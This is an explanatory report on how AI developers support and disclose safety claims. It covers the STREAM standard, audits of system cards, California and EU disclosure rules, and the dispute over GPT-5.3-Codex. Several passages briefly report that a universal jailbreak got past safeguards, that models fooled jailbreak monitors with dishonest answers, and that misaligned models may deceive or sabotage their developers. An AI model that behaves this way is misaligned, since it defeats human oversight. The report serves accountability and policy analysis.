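OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. The company says it is working with industry partners on a shared rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system would let readers compare safeguard claims directly, which they cannot do while each developer chooses its own attacks to test against.

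### Two complaints about the word "safety"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object to how AI companies use the word "safety". Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that these companies adopted the terms of safety-critical engineering without the risk tolerances that gave them meaning. In fields such as nuclear power, society decided how much risk it would accept, and engineers had to show that a system stayed within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the AI industry has substituted looser terms and methods, which they call "safety revisionism". They are especially concerned about military uses, where a lower standard could lead to deaths.

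Civil aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be no likelier than about one in a billion per flight hour. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes two of xAI's criteria for accepting the risk of deployment: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The figures can't be compared directly, because xAI's criteria measure bad answers rather than deaths, and the low scores for risk tolerance suggest that companies have rarely worked out how the two are connected. A developer could fairly reply that aviation has decades of accident records and AI does not. Without those records, developers have a good reason not to invent a one-in-a-billion figure, but they also have a reason to use the word "safe" sparingly.

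The second complaint is that the word "safe" covers more and more. A paper at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society argued that the concept of AI safety is widening. The company policies already range from engineered pathogens to insecure code, and they cover both what criminals might do with a model and what a model might do by itself. As the word covers more harms, readers learn less from an unqualified "safe", and a company can more easily test for one harm and take credit for the rest.

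There is still a good case for a broad term. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that treating the field as mainly about existential risk can exclude researchers who work on other dangers, and that much safety research addresses practical problems in current systems. A company that reserved "safety" for catastrophes could also call its product safe without ever testing the code it generates, even though most of Cohere's customers, for example, are far more likely to receive insecure code than help with a pathogen.

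## The STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests

A company that rates a model below a danger threshold usually cites test scores. Outsiders can't judge the rating unless they know how the company got those scores and what it thinks they mean. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for what a system card should include about each chemical or biological test. Most of the eight authors worked at METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models. They had consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies.

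STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for red-teaming or for uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. They also warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because it grades only the reporting. A company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, provided it disclosed enough for outsiders to notice the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later project that collects evaluation reports in one place, uses the word "safetywashing" for the danger that developers will present complete paperwork as proof of good testing.

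### What the criteria ask for

| Group | Criteria | What the card should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns, what its scores could show, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
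| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

At most 23 of the 28 criteria normally apply to one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people has different criteria from a test graded by a model.

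Each criterion lists the minimum details a card must give and further details needed for full credit. A card that gives all the minimum details "partially satisfies" the criterion and earns half a point. To "satisfy" it and earn a full point, the card must also give all or most of the further details. A card that misses any of the minimum earns nothing, even if it includes many of the further details. For example, one criterion covers what a score can show. A company earns half a point by writing that a low score would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. To earn the full point, it must also state how low the score must be, justify that threshold, and say whether it chose the threshold before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can scrutinise the tests properly only if a card fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

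Several criteria connect a test result to a safety claim. The first is that the company names the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the abilities that would help. The paper's hypothetical example is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science education, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. For full credit, the company must explain why the test is a good measure of how much the model would help such a group.

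Under the next criterion, a report should state what scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. In another invented example, a company decides beforehand that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model can't give expert help with laboratory problems, because novices score 60% and answering the questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. For the same reason, a higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and the company would have to test further.

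A separate criterion covers the overall conclusion, which usually depends on several tests. The card should state what results would have falsified the conclusion and, for full credit, whether the company registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside party. In the paper's example, the risk rating goes up if three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and red-teamers bypassing the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. A company could satisfy this criterion with a bad rule. It would earn full marks for writing that only a perfect score on every test would change its mind, but critics would have a specific rule to challenge.

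The card should state whether the company tested the released version or an earlier one, which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get around them. If a model refused half of the questions, its low score is poor evidence of what it knows. But OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. Testing only the version without refusals would have underestimated the model.

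For a human baseline, the card should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, and how much time and what tools they had. Poorly motivated experts would score low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A company without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. If that comparison is always with other models, the baseline can drift upwards, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting".

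All of this has to be in the card itself. A baseline in the benchmark's original paper earns no credit unless the company restates it there.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had co-written STREAM, applied it to real system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* scored OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered one card per company, and included only companies that had voluntarily committed to testing for these dangers and cards with enough detail to compare. These cards are therefore probably better than those of the industry as a whole. The companies had published all three before STREAM existed.

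For most tests, two of the three researchers separately scored every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the differences and settled a few by majority vote. Only one person initially scored the Gemini card. The researchers also sent their results to the companies and considered their objections before finalising the scores.

| Card and test | Criteria at least partially satisfied | Share |
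|---|---|---|
| o3: ProtocolQA, open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3: long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4: LAB-Bench, the best score for any test on the card | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: virology and weapons-knowledge tests, the best score for any test on the card | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The companies often left out different things. Reed and colleagues took the best score any card received on each criterion and found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partially satisfied, eight of them fully. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it gave no human scores for the virology test.

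No card met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partially. Reed and colleagues single out three: a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. Anthropic's card reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. (With 33 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score of 60% is about 17 percentage points either way.) Companies can show a sample without revealing the dangerous parts, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it published a partly redacted test question.

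Anthropic came closest to stating what would falsify its verdict. It gave thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they would combine to change the verdict. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally.

The scores involve some judgement, and the researchers were applying a standard they had helped write. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their assessments. They also caution that three cards from one spring may not represent current practice, and say that reporting seems to have become more detailed over time.

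### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether models can work out what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks the single correct answer, but SecureBio recommends a harder one in which the model must pick every correct answer. With five options, random guessing would succeed 20% of the time in the first format and about 3% of the time in the second. SecureBio later tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, in the harder format.

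| Format | o1 | o3 | Claim a reader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer (OpenAI's card) | 59% | 59% | o3 is no better than o1 at solving problems in virology experiments |
| Pick every correct answer (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% | o3 is better than o1, with about a quarter more questions right |

The first claim is reassuring, because a model no better than its predecessor at this work should add little to the danger. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated and could no longer distinguish the two models.

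OpenAI named the format in its card, so an expert could have spotted the problem. But it didn't explain how the format might affect the comparison, although it had explained this clearly for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the card. The card used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

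A card that left out the format altogether would be more misleading. Suppose OpenAI had reported that its next model scored 50% without saying that it had switched to the harder format. Readers would have compared this with o3's 59% and concluded that the new model was weaker, when it had beaten o3's score of 44% on the harder format.

The format also affects comparisons with people. Google DeepMind, as Stein-Perlman had complained, gave no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison flatters the model, however, because the experts had taken the harder format and Gemini the easier one. (Since the card had no human scores, those that the Future of Life Institute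 listed for it in July 2025 probably came from elsewhere.)

### Who ran the tests

STREAM covers the people who grade the answers, but it has no separate criterion for who ran the tests or who paid them. Earlier the same year, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a way to report this. An audit card records the testers' expertise and background, what they tested and how, and what access, time and computing power they had. It also covers how they were chosen and paid, any conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. Testers should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The information can go in a section of a system card.

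Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside testers produced between 2023 and 2025, giving each part of the audit card 0, 1 or 2 points. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only three reports disclosed anything about how the developer chose the testers, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described people hired to provide human baselines. Seven reports stated what access or resources the testers had. None included the last of the eight parts of a scoped claim, the conditions under which its findings would go out of date.

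Some outside testers now publish much of this information. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio states that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter on OpenAI's programming interface turned off. Readers can tell from this that the testers had about a week, and that the results concern what the model could do without that filter. (It beat every human expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests.)

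SecureBio has also published its rules for such work, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. SecureBio discloses whether a developer paid for an assessment and refuses funding that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't have unfavourable findings removed, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. These disclosures matter in such a small field. SecureBio wrote the virology test, two of its staff helped write STREAM, and it takes money from some of the companies whose models it assesses.

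### Use since August 2025

No developer appears to have said publicly that it follows STREAM, and no one appears to have adapted it to other risks or used it to score the system cards of 2026. Developers may still have adopted some of its recommended practices. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no indicative threshold for one of GPT-6.2's laboratory simulations, which is the kind of statement STREAM recommends.

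McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly easy. Cybersecurity reports shared at least one gap with the chemical and biological ones, which was that they didn't state their thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they did not do well enough on professional-level exercises. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Deep Research, one of OpenAI's systems, had solved 70% of those exercises, and that OpenAI never said what share would be too high. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to be reassuring, but it didn't give its thresholds either.

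Government bodies have begun to ask for some of the same information. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises testers to state an evaluation's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by an international network of government AI institutes, builds on the NIST draft. It tells outside testers to define what they are measuring before they start, consider human or AI baselines, and record each change they make to prompts or scoring rules while refining a test. But it does not cover how to interpret results, the part of STREAM that links scores to a safety claim.

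Outsiders have also reviewed companies' conclusions without using STREAM. MCNAIR examined Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for rare weapons experts. It urged the company to develop new tests for that ability with third parties, run more tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

### Cost and secrecy

Under STREAM, a company fills in up to 18 entries for each test and five for the card as a whole, so reporting ten benchmarks could take 185 entries. In practice the work is lighter, because the company can describe its threat model, model versions and standard test conditions once. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, many of which took only a few sentences. They also provide a three-page template, which they hope might even save companies time, though nobody seems to have measured this. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal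 for standard evaluation reports, recommends studying both the effort of reporting and how well readers understand the result.

Human baselines can cost more. In STREAM's invented example, 15 experts are each paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. That is a small sum for OpenAI or Google but could matter to a small testing organisation. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that thorough reporting can take time away from testing. STREAM accepts high cost as a reason for not having a baseline. Often a baseline costs almost nothing, because the benchmark's creators have already published human scores that the company can copy.

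The secrecy objection is more serious, because a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would share fully specified threat models and in-depth methods only within trusted networks. STREAM allows third-party attestation. A company can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it confirms in the card that it gave them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for the relevant point.

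This protects the information while giving readers more than the company's word, but readers have to trust the independent body. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues noted that developers choose whether to give outside testers access to their models, so a body that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. An attestation would be more convincing if it came with the information on an audit card, especially how long the reviewers had and who paid them.

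Companies that leave out falsification conditions may be less worried about secrecy than about committing to a fixed rule while the science is unsettled. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list of falsifying results, which the company could revise later, if it was published before the tests were run.

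## What California and the EU require developers to state

STREAM is voluntary, as model cards were when Mitchell and colleagues proposed them. California and the European Union now legally require some of the same disclosures. California requires a public report with fairly little detail and penalises false statements. The EU expects a much more detailed justification, but the public may see only a summary.

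### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, a way to contact the company, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can put all of this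 in a system card.

In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act sets no format for the summaries. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the act does not separately require them to report what those evaluators found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released in February, goes well beyond this minimum by reporting that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak was a single message that got prohibited cyber answers on about 78% of a test set within 200 tries. Merely naming the institute as a tester would have met the rule on evaluators, although leaving out such a result could make other claims in the card misleading.

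The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute materially by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or by evading its developer's or user's control. A hack in which a criminal closely directs the model would seem to fall outside the cyberattack category, though companies' own thresholds often cover that kind of help.

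The definition also excludes information that people can find in a similar form in "a source other than a foundation model". This settles part of the argument over baselines, because a developer can't use the exclusion to dismiss its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives them.

Companies may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what they remove. Large developers send confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Late amendments removed these summaries from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

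### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban can cover statements outside transparency reports, such as those in a launch post or an interview.

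The act excuses good-faith statements, provided they were "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive's careless claim would not qualify for this exception, even if the executive sincerely believed it. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the exception among the bill's amendments, along with a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The United States Studies Centre gives $10 million for repeated violations, but that figure does not appear in the enacted text. For a company just big enough to count as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act also bans misleading statements by smaller frontier developers, but it sets no fine for them because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

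The ban could lead cautious lawyers to prefer vague claims, because a prosecutor would find it easier to disprove "no tester got past our filters in 40 hours" than "our model is safe". The required summaries limit how vague a large developer can be, but only about catastrophic risk. The act doesn't penalize a company for an unfounded claim that its chatbot is safe for children.

### The EU's model report

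The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that these models could cause. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies can comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, though according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an online guide, they may demonstrate compliance by other means. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

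Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories write a "model report" for each covered model. Its central part contains three things:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

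The requirement to state such conditions is unusual, and none of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored included any. The company behind the invented Model X relied on filters, so it might list a repeatable way past them or the theft of the model's weights. A company must update its report if a listed condition occurs. It must also generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. If a planned model change would undermine the justification, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing it.

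As evidence, the report must also describe how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the results compare with human baselines where these exist. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues scored included any such samples.

The chapter covers models and not the products built from them. Under the European Commission text, however, assessments should also consider the surrounding system, other software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. This provision at least partly avoids the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised.

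Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, which is more than most company frameworks did when Stelling and colleagues graded them. But it doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster.

### Who reads it

The model report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must submit it before they put the model on the market. The code allows a delay of up to 15 working days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report containing the justification.

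The public is entitled to far less. Signatories have to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and signatories can remove sensitive material. They don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. Readers may therefore never see the conditions under which a company's justification lapses, and without those they can't tell whether an earlier claim still holds.

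Secrecy keeps sensitive details from attackers, as with STREAM's third-party attestation, and a company may be more open about its doubts in private. But independent researchers can't check whether the regulator is being too lenient.

These EU rules also contain no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information in answer to a formal request or for breaching its duties under the act.

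The table compares the two sets of rules with the eight parts of a scoped claim.

| Part | California: public transparency report of a large developer | EU: model report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The release date, with a new report for each new or substantially modified model | Every version released or used, and how their safeguards and risks differ |
| Risk | Catastrophic risk, as the act defines it | Each systemic risk identified, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
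| Threat actor | Not required | No separate entry, though the risk scenarios should describe one where it matters |
| Access and deployment surface | Intended uses and general restrictions; internal use goes in a confidential summary | Actual and expected uses, including the company's own, and assumptions about integration into other systems |
| Kind of argument | Not required | A justification of acceptability, without a duty to classify it as inability, propensity or safeguards |
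| Evidence and test conditions | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside involvement | Detailed results, methods, samples and available reports by outside evaluators |
| Residual risk and uncertainty | Not required separately | Risk estimates, a comparison with and without safeguards, and the main uncertainties |
| Conditions for lapsing | None, apart from the new report after a substantial modification | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

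A large developer could arguably meet California's rule on risk summaries by writing that it had assessed biological risk under its framework, found that the model was below the framework's threshold, and had one outside organisation check part of the work. Readers would not learn whether the threshold concerned novices or experts, or whether the model was incapable of giving dangerous help or a filter was blocking it.

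### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California, however, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the exact wording of those frameworks now has legal consequences. This became clear within weeks, when OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had launched with a High classification for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

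*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported five days later that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The group claimed that a High cyber rating required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

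The argument comes down to three passages in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025.

| Where it appears | Wording | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, list of safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's, because it has no further condition |
| High cybersecurity, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass technical safeguards could undermine the company's control of all other risks | OpenAI's, because the danger described needs both abilities |
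| Long-range autonomy, "potential response" | Calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories" | The Midas Project's if taken literally, though OpenAI could say that it applies only to models with long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. The Midas Project interpreted the High cyber rating as enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI thought the safeguards applied only to models with both the High rating and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

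Before the accusation, OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It explained the intended meaning and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. After the accusation, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

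Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The critics read the text more accurately, because the condition OpenAI relies on is in the column that explains the danger, not in the list of required safeguards. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, also described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reading does fit the framework's purpose, because a model that can hack but can't act alone for long is less likely to escape control.

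Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI, however. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should argue the point with evidence in a safeguards report, rather than use it to avoid writing one. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only after they had happened, would not have been adequate for such a report.

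The burden of proof also differs between the two readings. OpenAI treated the model as High for cyber because it couldn't rule the capability out, but it treated the autonomy capability as absent because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it had no robust test. The evidence in the card was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI thought the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

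Under SB 53, a company that misreads its own framework may violate the law both by failing to comply with the framework and by making a misleading statement that it did comply. The good-faith exception covers only the statement. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it matters whether a revision clarifies the framework or changes it. By calling its wording ambiguous, OpenAI presented its note as a clarification of the existing rule.

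No authority appears to have ruled on the complaint, so what the framework required in February remains an open question. That month, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a cyberattack on Hugging Face by experimental models. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

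In August, OpenAI announced that monitors would check GPT-6 Astra for risky actions and misalignment whenever it was used as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and would trigger a security response that could interrupt the model. This goes further than the after-the-fact monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it doesn't settle what the 2025 wording meant.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act will add a second set of state duties on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue them for false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

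New York differs most clearly from California in its deadline for reporting safety incidents. Developers must report an incident to the state within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days (24 hours if people are in imminent danger). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted the same contrast in earlier versions of the two bills. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which could give the state more capacity to check their statements.

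No federal law yet imposes comparable duties. In October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. A voluntary framework alone would not displace California's SB 53, but a federal statute could, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

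## Proposals to grade each claim by its evidence

Three proposals from 2026 would add evidence tags to safety claims, showing what kind of evidence supports a claim and who could check it. One is for conference papers, one for companies' public documents and one for outside audits. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to label a safety claim with the strength of its evidence.

### Three tiers for conference papers

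Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford have proposed to NeurIPS that authors attach a "claim inventory" to any paper that makes safety claims about the most capable models. For each claim, the authors would state its scope and uncertainties, list the materials needed to check it, and say who may see them. The idea is similar to STREAM's but covers every kind of risk. The proposal distinguishes five main types of claim.

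| Type of claim | Example | What outsiders usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench | The prompts, the instructions to graders, the reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment improvement | Training on human feedback cut toxic output by 80% | The program that scored answers during training, and the test procedure |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above a threshold | The test procedure and the reason for the threshold |
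| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks and the scoring guide |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The detailed method |

(The first example is poorly chosen, because HarmBench's prompts are public.)

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims are the least reproducible, which they call an "evidential inversion". The least consequential claims in their ranking are results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, for which researchers usually publish the code, the model and the test pictures. Results on safety benchmarks matter more, but developers often publish only a summary figure. Red-team findings on weapons matter more still, but the published accounts run to a few paragraphs and omit the procedure. They rank model cards' conclusions about systemic risk as the most consequential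 and least reproducible.

This ranking is Vishwarupe and colleagues' own judgement, informed by two published indexes of company practice rather than a count of claims. It is still plausible, partly because claims about dangerous subjects are important but their test materials are secret. The paper also cites research suggesting that the hidden details matter. In one study, differences in reported jailbreak success rates were often explained better by how teams measured jailbreaks than by the quality of the attacks. In another, models gave dishonest answers that fooled every jailbreak monitor that relied on reading their output.

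Their proposed remedy is to assign each claim to a tier.

- **Public.** The authors release everything needed to rerun the test. The claim gets full scientific support.
- **Controlled.** Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the materials. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted.** Nobody outside can see the materials, even in confidence, and the authors must explain why. The claim can stay in the paper only as background.

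The last of these rules bars authors from using restricted evidence to argue that a model is "below threshold", that "mitigations" are "adequate" or that the results justify release. If a paper's main finding depends on such evidence, NeurIPS should not treat it as an empirical safety paper.

The proposal includes an invented paper with one claim in each tier. The public claim is that training raised the model's refusal rate on a public set of questions from 71% to 94%. The controlled claim is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about weapons. The panel accepts this claim but notes that the AI judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 grades could be wrong, and the paper's comparison with the threshold did not allow for this. The restricted claim, that 90 days of monitoring suggested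 no rise in incidents, remains as context.

The restricted tier could stop a company with excellent secret evidence from publishing a true conclusion. That drawback seems acceptable in a scientific paper, whose readers expect more than the author's word.

The plan would begin with five extra questions on the authors' checklist. Most authors would need minutes to answer them, but those making safety claims might need several hours. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers. Each review would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time. Labels and penalties would follow in the third year, and the conference could reject a paper outright if its authors had claimed the controlled tier in bad faith.

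Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that safety tests are too sensitive to share, and they reply that medical ethics boards already review confidential data. Some critics say that reproducing a test is pointless when real use differs from the test; they reply that a scope statement at least makes the difference visible. They propose logging who opened what and excluding anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, to address the risk that companies could influence the panel or that members could leak material. They concede that there are few qualified reviewers and that some have ties to the companies.

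The other two objections are harder to answer. Companies do not need a conference's approval to influence governments, and stricter rules might drive them away from peer review. The reply is that companies still seek the legitimacy of peer review, and the rules would cover only claims for which they seek it. This is true, but the rules would then miss most of the claims that accompany a release, because companies make them in system cards and risk reports that they publish themselves. A company could also move the sentence about a threshold from its paper to a blog post.

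### A score out of 100 for company documents

System cards and company frameworks are the subject of the second proposal, by Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*. It is one person's work, written partly as a sample for job applications. A reader rates the public support for a claim in eight categories, from 0 (absent or purely rhetorical) to 4 (explicit, backed by evidence, and open to challenge and updating). Each category has a weight, and the weights add up to 100:

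score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 4)

Samadi tries this on a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its results and its reasons for deployment with each major release, though it may redact or summarise the details.

| Category | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim object and scope | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Threat model and route to harm | 12 | 2 | 6 |
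| Capability evidence and elicitation | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold and decision rule | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Safeguards and residual risk | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Governance and challenge | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Transparency, redaction and uncertainty | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring, incidents and revision | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 61 |

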